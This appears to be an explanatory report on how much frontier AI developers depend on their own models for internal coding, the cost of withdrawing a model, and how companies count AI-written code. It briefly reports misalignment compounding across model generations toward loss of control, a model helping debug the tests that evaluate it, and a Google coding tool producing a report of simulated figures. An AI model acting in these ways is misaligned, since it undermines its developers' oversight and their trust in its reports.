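# Frontier AI developers' dependence on their own models for internal work

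## What it means for a developer to depend on its own model

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They sell access to these models and also use them internally to write software, run experiments, analyse test results and help train the next model. This internal use often starts before the public can use the model.

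Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase. This AI-written share doesn't show whether Anthropic could stop using Claude if it found good reason to distrust it, such as a fault in its training or signs that it was working towards goals nobody had given it. If the company stopped, it might lose four-fifths of its programming, or its staff might go back to last year's model and work a little more slowly.

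Dependence matters for catastrophic risk because a developer can correct a mistake in a model only while it can still do without that model. Repairs take time, and something else has to do the work in the meantime. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI promises to slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. How far such a promise can be relied on depends partly on how much the company would lose by keeping it. The potential harm is greater when models help build their successors. Anthropic describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which today's rare cases of misalignment (a model pursuing ends that its developer did not intend) compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. It also describes the possibility that well-aligned models find solutions people have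 missed.

### How a code change travels

Programmers at a software company normally edit a separate copy of the shared codebase and have their changes reviewed before adding them to it. When someone asks for a change, such as a bug fix or a new feature, a programmer creates a working copy called a branch, edits the code there, and saves the edits in steps called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for review. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, a pull request gathers the discussion, the automated test results and a line-by-line view of the changes in one place. Colleagues comment and ask for corrections. Once the change has passed the required reviews and tests, someone merges it into the codebase.

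A coding agent is a model set up to read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. Such agents can now act at every point on this path, though how much they do alone varies a good deal. GitHub describes a fairly cautious arrangement for its Copilot agent. A person assigns the agent a written request, the agent opens a draft pull request and adds commits as it works, and people review the result and can send it back.

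One team at OpenAI has gone much further, building an internal product of about a million lines of code, none of them written by a person (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). An engineer describes a task, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it, answers their comments, and repeats the process until they have no more objections. People may review the pull request but do not have to, and the agent often merges its own work. Lopopolo cautions that this relies heavily on the structure and tooling of that one codebase, so it would be a mistake to treat it as normal practice across the company.

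At Anthropic, too, the model both writes code and reviews it. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. Withdrawing Claude would therefore remove both a code writer and a reviewer. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

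### Use and dependence

Heavy use amounts to dependence only if stopping is costly. An office can send every parcel with one courier and still change couriers tomorrow.

Evidence of heavy use is easy to find. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the use of Codex is nearly universal within OpenAI and has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT there. But this leaves open how much work would cease if Codex went away, and how much would simply move to another tool. If anything, the second half of the finding points to some flexibility, since the staff had already dropped one tool for another in little more than a year. (They moved to a tool they presumably found better. Moving to a worse one is a harder test.)

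A developer can also depend heavily on its model where it appears to use it little, because some of the most important work produces few lines of code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the Codex team used early versions of that model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes another such job, writing security-critical code. The share of code written by AI counts every line equally, but a few hundred lines that control who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may matter more than a hundred thousand lines of dashboard code.

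### What "stopping" can mean

Withdrawal means that a developer stops using a particular model internally, either temporarily or permanently. The fallback is whatever does the work afterwards, whether an older model, another company's model, or people. The question "Could they stop using it?" can refer to three tasks of very different sizes: withdrawing a single model, withdrawing every model in the same family, or removing what the model has already produced.

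The mildest way to lose access is the withdrawal of a single model, which developers have done for short periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had missed. Ordinary software companies can face a similar situation. In *Going back in time* (2026), a programmer describes how an employer cut off access to the newest models, leaving staff to fall back on an in-house tool that picks from a pool of older ones, the most capable being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

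A developer that distrusts its current model can return to last year's if the fault is peculiar to one training run, but last year's model is equally suspect if the fault lies in data, training methods or safety tests that the whole model family shares. Clearing the older model may also be difficult, because developers use related models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, points out that the evaluators came largely from the model's own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Still, a developer in this position could have trouble showing that a problem was confined to one model, and if it could not, it would have to fall back on a competitor's model or its own staff working unaided.

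Switching a model off stops its new work but leaves its old work in place, and removing that work is a different kind of task. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Checking a fix takes less time than writing one, but the checker needs much of the same unfamiliar context, and these 800 fixes are a small fraction of what Claude has merged.

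Some of a model's past work also affects whether anyone would notice a problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, and warned that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand. The company did not think the risk significant in this case, because it considered dangerous goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods and had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. But the search for evidence relied partly on infrastructure the model had helped debug.

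If early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped to train the final one, the final model is also a product of their work, and a developer that came to distrust them would have to decide what to do about it. The developer would presumably re-examine security, evaluation and training code first and accept the rest as it is.

### The cost of withdrawal

The withdrawal cost is the output lost by moving to the best fallback that the developer still trusts, plus the cost of the change itself:

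W = V(model) − V(best trusted fallback) + cost of changing over

Here V is output over a set period, such as a month, with the named model or fallback doing its part of the work. Output has to mean finished, useful work, not lines of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Any rechecking or removal of old work belongs in the last term and could easily outweigh everything else.

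As a hypothetical example of the formula, a developer's staff might produce 100 units of output a month without AI, 300 with last year's model and 400 with this year's. The example leaves out the cost of changing over for now.

| What the developer withdraws | Best trusted fallback | Monthly output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None needed | 400 | 0% |
| This year's model | Last year's model | 300 | 25% |
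| Both models | Staff without AI | 100 | 75% |
| Both models, after staff have lost skills | Staff without AI, out of practice | 80 | 80% |

This year's model adds 300 units to what people could do alone, but withdrawing it would reduce output by only 100, because last year's model would still supply the other 200. So a developer can benefit greatly from AI without losing much if it gives up a particular model. This holds only while the older model is still running, still trusted, and not too far behind. If next year's model raised output to 800, falling back one generation would cut output by half instead of a quarter.

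The size of the loss also affects how much evidence a developer is likely to want before withdrawing a model. It might act on a strong suspicion if the loss were 25%, but if the loss were 75% and its competitors were still at work, it would probably want something close to proof, which is hard to get about a model's hidden aims.

Switching models also takes work. If the switch to last year's model takes a one-time 60 units, the total loss from withdrawal over one month is 100 + 60 = 160 units, or 40% of normal output. Over a year it is 1,200 + 60 = 1,260 units out of 4,800, or about 26%. A short withdrawal can therefore take a larger share of output than a long one, so an estimate of W means little unless it states the period.

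The makeup of those 60 units depends on how closely the developer has fitted its work to the model. Lopopolo's team organized its codebase to be legible to Codex first. The team accepts code that does not match human taste, and it writes the error messages of its automated checks as repair instructions for the agent. Lopopolo notes that such arrangements also help other agents that work on the same code, so switching to a different agent might be fairly easy. Switching to people would be harder, because they would inherit a million lines of code that no person wrote. Human help can also decline in smaller ways. OpenAI says that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, that attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and that one team has stopped holding sessions. Stopping was reasonable, but if the agents went away,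 somebody would have to start the sessions again.

This might not show up in the AI-written share. Suppose that AI writes 80% of the invented developer's code and, for simplicity, that code is its only output. With this year's model, AI produces 320 units and people produce 80. After the switch to last year's model, AI produces 240 and people produce 60. Output has dropped by a quarter, but the share is still 80%.

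The AI-written share of Lopopolo's codebase has been 100% from the start, but his team's pace has risen. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave, reports a twentyfold rise, from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT‑5.2 to 70 a week with the later GPT‑5.5. The starting figure looks like a mistake. Lopopolo's own article gives 3.5 per engineer per *day*, and only that fits his total of roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, since even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have produced little more than 500. On the daily figure, and if the 70 is also per engineer, the pace rose about fourfold. Better tooling probably accounts for part of that, and pull requests vary in size, so these numbers don't show how much output the team would lose by going back to GPT‑5.2, even though the AI-written share would still be 100%.

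## What companies have said about the share of code written by AI

Executives have given most of these percentages while speaking to investors, interviewers or conference audiences. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2024), told investors on an earnings call that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave later figures in answers to analysts, which are in the transcripts of parent company Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Google's best-known figure, 75%, dates from its Cloud Next conference in April 2026. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports it along with an older figure of around 30%.

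Anthropic's figures come from a wider range of speakers. Ryan Greenblatt collected two from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a sceptical check published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, gives one from the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a lower one from a company spokesperson. Business Today (2026) quotes the finance chief, Krishna Rao, from a podcast. Only the figure in *When AI builds itself* comes from a written report by Anthropic. The Microsoft and Meta figures come from press accounts in TechSpot and in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

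| Date | Company and speaker | Wording | Percentage of what | Method given? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, Sundar Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code" | New code that engineers reviewed and accepted | No | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Google, Sundar Pichai | Around 30% | New code | None reported | Kanchwala |
| April 2025 | Microsoft, Satya Nadella | 20% to 30% "written by software" | Code in the company's repositories and some projects | None reported | TechSpot |
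| September 2025 | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | Unclear | No | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Unclear | No | Redwood Research |
| 29 October 2025 | Google, Anat Ashkenazi | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Probably new code | No | Alphabet |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, Boris Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company | None reported | Nolan |
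| January 2026 | Anthropic, a spokesperson | Between 70% and 90% | Code across the company | None reported | Nolan |
| 4 February 2026 | Google, Anat Ashkenazi | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents" | Probably new code | No | Alphabet |
| 22 April 2026 | Google, Sundar Pichai | 75%, AI-generated and approved by engineers | New code | None reported | Kanchwala |
| April 2026 | Meta | Levels similar to Google's by midyear (a target) | Unclear | None reported | Semafor |
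| May 2026 | Anthropic, Krishna Rao | "90 plus percent of our code" | Unclear | None reported | Business Today |
| May 2026, published 4 June | Anthropic, written report | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Lines merged to production | In part | Anthropic |

### Loose wording

Google has worded each of its figures differently. In 2024, Pichai spoke of new code. A year later, Ashkenazi said "all code", which would literally mean half of everything Google has ever written, though she can hardly have meant that. In February 2026, she said agents wrote half of the code. If she meant agents alone, the full AI-written share would have been above 50%, because tools that complete a line as the programmer types would have added to it. But she may have been using "agents" loosely.

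The timing of Google's figures is also odd. Its share was nearly half in late October 2025, about half in early February and three-quarters eleven weeks later. The share may have jumped, Ashkenazi may have repeated the autumn figure in February, or Google may have changed what it counts. Without a stated method, outsiders cannot tell which. Later sources do not settle the question. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave no company-wide share, only the example of a Chrome browser team that expects to finish a two-year job in three months. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still citing the April figure in late October.

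A company-wide percentage also doesn't show whose AI wrote the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google's engineers use its own Gemini models, but that the company lets some employees at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, use Anthropic's Claude Code. Google could report the same 75% if it let nobody use Claude. But because some employees do have access, they would already know how to work with a competitor's tool if Google came to distrust Gemini.

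Secondhand reports lose some of the precision that the speakers do give, through small errors that mostly make the claims bigger. TechSpot reports Nadella's figure as 20% to 30%, but Nolan's article gives it as "about 30%." Nadella's phrase "written by software" could also cover older code generators that don't use language models. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, turns Anthropic's claim about merged code into one about Anthropic's code in general.

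Meta's figure differs from the others because it is a target for what managers want. Setting the target may also affect the share of code written by AI. A team that has to reach 75% can do so by giving agents its hardest work, or by having them write many tests and helper scripts while people work as before.

For OpenAI, Nolan cites only a personal statement from a researcher who posts as Roon and says AI now writes all of his code. Cherny says the same about himself, and reports submitting 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. There is no particular reason to doubt either of them, but a company can employ many people like this, and whole teams like Lopopolo's at OpenAI, while AI writes well below 100% of its code overall. The argument over Amodei's prediction was largely about this difference between some teams and the whole company.

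### Amodei's prediction

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, it might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant. The forecast was bold even for his own company, because Anthropic later said that Claude's share of merged code had been in the low single digits until Claude Code came out as a research preview that February.

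The six months in Amodei's prediction ended in September 2025. That month he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and complained that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The range he gave is wide, since people would write 30% of the code at the low end and 10% at the high end.

In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was so "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Journalists emphasized the first remark, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. According to that article, he also described teams as roughly ten times more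 productive and argued that a company in this position needs just as many engineers as before, possibly more.

Greenblatt checked the claim, reading it charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. He counted code that enters a shared codebase or gets deployed, including work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI. He excluded synthetic training data and code that models produce during their own training. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. He thought the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it covered all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. He judged the prediction false, at least in its ordinary sense.

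Greenblatt's 50% estimate is less certain than it looks because he based it on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, without access to the company's records. It also conflicts with the claim of at least one Anthropic employee, who had said at a conference that the true figure was 90%. Commenters on the forum copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* were split. A programmer with more than twenty years' experience thought even 50% was far too high, while another found it plausible because AI's share of their own code had probably reached that level a few months earlier.

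Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the prediction was. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, which he took to imply roughly a 65% chance of success within six. That leaves a 35% chance of failure, so the miss was consistent with Amodei's forecast. Greenblatt, who had expected a miss, reckoned that a full forecast of his own would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which he presented as a modest win. A bit here is a doubling of the probability given to the actual outcome, so someone who had put 70% on a miss would have scored log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1 bit better than Amodei.

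Greenblatt was harsher about Amodei's failure to clearly withdraw "absolutely true" afterwards. Amodei had reasons to leave the claim standing, since it made him look right and made AI progress look fast. Greenblatt thought this mattered because Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on other people trusting what it says about its models. In Amodei's defense, he said that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could come away with roughly the right idea, and that people often quote the twelve-month forecast without its "may". Greenblatt also wanted company leaders to make more short-term predictions, and worried that his own post would discourage them.

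If Amodei meant all software, his prediction was much less accurate. The Information asked Claude about the prediction, and Claude gave him an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, also supports this conclusion. It found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from US programmers on GitHub.

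### What Anthropic's 2026 figure changes

Anthropic's written figure of more than 80% came out about fifteen months after Amodei's prediction and nine months after its deadline. The share had risen as he predicted, but more slowly. Anthropic would presumably have said so if it had passed 90% on this measure. Greenblatt had guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true in nine to fifteen months, between December 2025 and June 2026. If merged lines were still short of 90% in May, even Greenblatt, who was sceptical of the prediction, may have been a little too optimistic about the pace.

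The 80% figure for May 2026 also makes Greenblatt's 50% easier to believe. If the company-wide share of merged code had been 90% in October 2025, it would have had to stall or fall over the next seven months, while the models kept getting better. A straight line from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 passes through roughly 45% in October. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, and the spokesperson's 70% to 90% in January, if it refers to merged code, would mean the share rose steeply over the winter. Still, 50% fits the end points much better than 90%.

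The 2026 report also gives Amodei's defenders some support. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, while its own figure covers only lines merged to production. Greenblatt had drawn nearly the same distinction the previous October. The leaders may therefore have had a real number in mind, for a broader body of code than most listeners would have assumed. Even so, they should have said what the number counted.

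Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the figure in a formal document and explain what it measured, and the company has now more or less done so. The points he and his commenters made about how to interpret such a figure still apply. One commenter pointed out that when a tool makes some kind of code easier to produce, people produce much more of it, so AI's share can rise sharply while human programmers write almost as much as before. Another imagined a company with nine simple web applications written entirely by AI and one codebase of core algorithms written by hand. If all ten are the same size, AI wrote 90% of the code, yet the company could lose its AI and still be able to work on the part it cares about most. A third passed on a remark from an Anthropic employee that most of the work happens in the remaining 10%. The remark is second-hand and dates from 2025, but it would explain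 how AI could write a very high share of the code while speeding up work only modestly.

The most useful suggestion in that discussion was to measure instead how much longer Anthropic would need to release the next Claude if it did not use the current one for coding. This is close to the withdrawal cost when the fallback is staff working unaided.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. This forecast, which runs until January 2027, will probably be harder to judge than his first one, because "most or all of software engineering" is even vaguer than "90% of the code".

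### Why the figures might run high

Nearly everyone who gives these numbers has a commercial interest in them. Cherny runs the product whose success he describes, and Pichai announced the 75% at a conference for Google's cloud customers. Ashkenazi gave her two figures as examples of higher productivity when analysts asked where Google could save money to pay for its spending on data centres. Anthropic, which investors then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its report while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted.

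Anthropic had a motive besides its commercial interests for reporting a high share. It argues in its report that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and the case for this option gets stronger the more of that development AI appears to be doing.

Companies with no frontier model to sell also report high figures. TechSpot lists Airbnb at 60%, Snap at more than 65% and DoorDash at probably close to two-thirds, but warns that some companies count new code, others shipped code, and others any work that AI assisted. The developers' figures are therefore unlikely to be pure salesmanship, though these other firms have their own reasons to look advanced. Snap cut its planned hiring in the same month it announced its figure, according to Semafor. TechSpot also lists the financial company Chime, which says that AI-assisted development rose from 29% to 84%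 of its shipped code in four months. That figure calls for caution because "assisted" could cover almost any use of AI.

Ordinary programmers report a smaller share. According to EconoTimes, 979 people surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The share written by AI was probably lower among all programmers, because everyone surveyed already used AI at work and the question also counted code that AI had only assisted. A frontier developer's share should be much higher, since its staff get the newest models first and often have unlimited use of them. The gap between 42% and Anthropic's 80% is therefore not evidence that Anthropic exaggerates, especially since the survey covers an earlier year.

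A share can also be high without anyone misreporting it. Greenblatt pointed out that staff at an AI company may use its model wherever they can, to learn what it does well and to test the product. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to pad their code. But an engineer may still use Claude for a two-line fix because everyone else does.

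In May 2026, a month after Pichai's announcement, 404 Media (2026) described dozens of memes on Memegen, Google's internal message board, about the failings of AI tools. The most popular, with more than 400 upvotes, showed a response from Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, stating that the figures in a report it had produced were simulated and did not come from live systems. Another showed a programmer happily generating massive changes with AI while the colleagues who had to review them looked on in horror. One employee estimated that between the high hundreds and the thousands of such memes had been posted in the past year, and said that more appear whenever Google announces a product or Jetski breaks down.

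Jokes on a message board are a poor sample of opinion at a company of Google's size, partly because people rarely make memes about tools that worked. The employees' own accounts are better evidence. One told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure of writing code, but everything else had become the bottleneck, including testing, build times and human review. He also described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily generate a hundred individual tasks with AI, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever. Another employee said that managers had cancelled a testing project and moved him to one about agents because AI projects now took priority. Google replied that it encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools, uses their feedback to improve them, and keeps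 people in the loop.

These complaints don't contradict the 75% figure, because generated code that an engineer dislikes, fixes and then approves still counts toward it. They do undermine the claims about speed that companies like to cite alongside the share. Pichai's statement that a complex code migration went six times faster than it could have a year earlier relies on an estimate of the slower time, and at least one Google employee says there is pressure to make such estimates high. Semafor called claims of this sort "pretty impossible to fact-check".

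The setting in which someone makes a claim is a fair guide to how far to trust it. In January 2026, Cherny said "pretty much 100%", while Anthropic's spokesperson said 70% to 90%. In May, Rao said "90 plus percent" on a podcast, while the company's written figure for that month was more than 80%. Both times, the informal number was higher than the official one. Greenblatt gives little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but says he believes precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, because more mechanisms there prevent falsehoods. Google's earnings calls are in between in reliability. Executives who mislead investors can face legal trouble, but it would be hard to prove a statement false when nobody has said what it measures.

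The lower written figure is also the best evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply inflate its numbers. Its leaders were already citing 90% in public, but the company published 80%, based on a narrower count. It explained in a note why the two figures differ and warned in the same report that lines of code measure quantity over quality. This shows restraint, though the company still chose what to measure and no outsider has audited the result. The ten-point difference matters because people write one line in five at 80% but only one in ten at 90%, which gives them half as much of the practice they would need if Claude were no longer available.

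## How a line of code is credited to AI

A company can honestly report that AI wrote 80% or 90% of the same month's code, depending on how it counts. A finished line of code doesn't show who wrote it, so companies and researchers need a procedure, called attribution, for crediting it to AI or to a person. They use five main kinds, and most have a known tendency to either overstate or understate AI's share.

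### Characters accepted in the editor

Google's published method starts from what happens in a programmer's editor. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share of code written with AI as

share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

The accepted characters come from code completion, in which the editor suggests how the code might continue and the programmer presses a key to accept it. In June 2024 the share was 50%, so Google's programmers accepted as many characters from the AI as they typed themselves.

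This formula ignores copied and pasted text, and programmers paste a great deal. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over four weeks in March 2025, AI's share was 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with them, even though the second figure still left out whole-file pastes and very long ones. These results imply that of every 100 characters counted in the second figure, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

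Much of the pasted text is probably existing code that a programmer has moved or copied. If so, leaving it out shows more fairly who writes new code. But programmers also paste answers from chatbots, and in those cases the lower figure understates AI's contribution.

Pichai's early announcements fit the lower version. In October 2024 he said "more than a quarter", although the formula without pastes had already given 50% in June. In April 2025 he said around 30%, just after the month for which the lower version gave 28.7%. Google hasn't confirmed that his figures came from that version.

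Google does not appear to have explained how it computes the 75% it announced in April 2026. The old formula would be a poor fit because an agent that edits files directly makes no suggestions for a programmer to accept one by one. Kanchwala reports Pichai as saying that engineers approve the code, so the company may now count code that has passed review. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a post on a coding-tool vendor's blog, supports this reading. It quotes Paige Bailey of Google as saying that AI generates more than half of the code that passes review each week and isn't later rolled back. If Google did switch from counting keystrokes to counting reviewed code, the switch could account for some of the rise from 30% to 75%. But a quotation on a vendor's blog is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain how Google knows which of the reviewed code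 came from AI.

Counting at the moment of acceptance can also mismeasure AI's share because people edit what they accept. The average accepted suggestion at Google added 62 characters. If a programmer accepts one of that length, deletes 40 characters and types 40 others, AI's share under the formula is 62 of 102 characters, or 61%. But only 22 of the 62 characters left in the file, or 35%, came from AI. The formula can also understate AI's share, since people delete plenty of their own typing.

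Completion also gets credit for text that the programmer was about to type anyway. Someone who types "Bu" and accepts the rest of "Build()" saves a few keystrokes and probably already knew what came next. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised the share by a relative 41% with a better system for reusing recent suggestions, which let the editor show more suggestions, and sooner. Google's programmers presumably wanted much the same code before and after that change. Without the tool, they would spend more time typing but would still write most of the code.

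### Matching merged lines to agent sessions

Once an agent writes whole files, it makes more sense to start from the merged code and work backwards. Anthropic publishes such a procedure for the dashboard it offers companies that use Claude Code.

When a team merges a pull request, the system extracts the lines the request adds. It then looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it, and compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions.

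Before comparing lines, it trims spaces at the ends, collapses repeated spaces, standardises quotation marks and converts everything to lower case, so that a change of formatting doesn't hide a match. It ignores lines of three characters or fewer and lines that hold only brackets or other trivial punctuation. It also skips certain files that programs generate automatically, including lock files (lists of the exact versions of software libraries a project uses), build output and recorded test data. It excludes lines over 1,000 characters because a program probably generated them too.

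People often edit Claude's code before they merge it. If the final version differs from Claude's by more than 20%, Claude gets no credit for it. Otherwise the line counts as Claude's, including the parts a person changed.

The dashboard then reports lines and pull requests separately, and the two figures can differ widely. A pull request counts as made with Claude Code if it contains at least one matched line. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and Claude wrote one line in each of nine of them. The dashboard would show Claude Code in 90% of the pull requests and 0.9% of the lines. A third figure counts lines accepted during sessions, including those that people later delete.

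Anthropic calls the line and pull request counts "deliberately conservative" and says they underestimate Claude Code's effect. For lines, this is mostly convincing. Claude gets no credit for work from a session more than 21 days before the merge, or for code that staff produce by calling Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. But some of the rules push the percentage up. Skipping generated files makes the total smaller, which raises Claude's share of the rest. Claude and a person can also write the same short line independently, and converting everything to lower case makes accidental matches slightly more likely. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens when Claude moves a human-written function to a different file. The lines would be new to that file and would appear in Claude's output, so the procedure might well credit them to Claude.

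Anthropic has not said that its own figures come from this procedure. *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, the January 2026 post that announced these line and pull request counts, puts the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70% to 90% for the company's own teams. It mentions that contribution data helped measure the tool's effect there, but doesn't connect the range to the matching rules. The wording is also weaker than in most of the company's public claims, since code written with "assistance" could include code that a person wrote with some help.

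The internal system may work differently. The product removes generated files before it calculates anything, while Anthropic's footnote to its 80% figure mentions auto-generated code among the lines not credited to Claude. This isn't conclusive, because the product's filters may miss some generated code.

### Labels left in commits

Many coding agents label the commits they help write. Claude Code, for example, can add a line to the commit message that names Claude as a co-author. Anyone can count these labels in public repositories without access to a company's session records, but the result depends heavily on which labels they search for.

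For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million public code repositories for several kinds of traces left by AI agents, including the agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a tag on the author's name, and the settings files that some agents leave in a project. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account, the signal they say most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. The full count is a minimum because some commits carry no trace.

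A label can also be lost when code is merged into the main codebase. Many teams use a "squash merge", which combines all the commits on a branch into one and can drop the labels on the originals. Khosravani and Mockus give this as the reason that OpenAI's Codex barely shows up in commits. They found 843 commits labeled as Codex's, while a separate census found 814,522 Codex pull requests. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests in that census. Counting only commits or only pull requests could therefore mislead a researcher about which agent people use more.

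Some labels overstate AI's contribution. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, they had to separate commits that an agent wrote from commits that a person wrote and an agent merely co-signed. A label also applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show how many of the lines the agent wrote. Still, missing labels are the bigger problem, so counts based on labels are generally too low.

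Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.5% of all public pull requests opened on GitHub on 30 November 2026 carried Claude Code's mark. It also reports that GitHub's Copilot agent fell 99% in four weeks, to 170 pull requests a week, and that Google's agent Jules fell to 9 a week from 13,700 a year earlier. It seems more likely that the labels changed, since two products from large companies rarely lose nearly all their users in the same month. Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real, but it also describes an earlier case in which Codex briefly seemed to disappear because a signal had stopped working. Conversely, the coding tool Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, and once it began to, roughly a million commits a month appeared in the count.

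A frontier developer could avoid most of this inside its own codebase by requiring every agent to sign its work and keeping the signatures through each merge. The signatures would also help the developer find a model's past work after the model is withdrawn.

### Asking the developers

The easiest method is to ask programmers how much of their code AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports a quarterly survey by DX, a company that studies how software teams work. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated what share of their merged code AI had written, and the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among people who used AI every day, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%. DX considered this a small change given how much the models had improved that winter, and suggested that most teams had not yet adapted their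 way of working. But an increase of about a quarter in three months is quite fast, so "holds steady" is an odd description.

Other surveys, which used different questions, produced higher figures. EconoTimes compares Sonar's survey with a survey of managers that Hanover Research conducted for the software company New Relic.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
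| DX, early 2026 | Developers at more than 500 organisations | Share of their merged code that AI wrote | Average of 27.4% |
| Sonar, on 2025 | 979 people who had used AI at work | Share of their code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Average of 42% |
| New Relic, published June 2026 | 200 US technology managers at larger companies already using AI for software | Share of their organisation's weekly code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 67% of them chose 51% to 75% |

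EconoTimes warns against averaging these results or combining them with Google's 75%, since each covers different people and a different kind of code. Even so, the managers gave much higher estimates than the programmers. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since "significantly refactored" includes old code that AI has reorganised, and from the sample, since New Relic chose companies that already used AI. Managers are also further from the code, and many have had to justify the cost of the tools.

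All these answers are guesses, because programmers don't keep count of the lines. The people Sonar surveyed expected their average to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027, but those predictions aren't yet evidence of use. DX plans to compare its survey with a system that tracks AI-written code automatically. That comparison would be more useful than another set of estimates, because it would show whether programmers tend to guess too high or too low.

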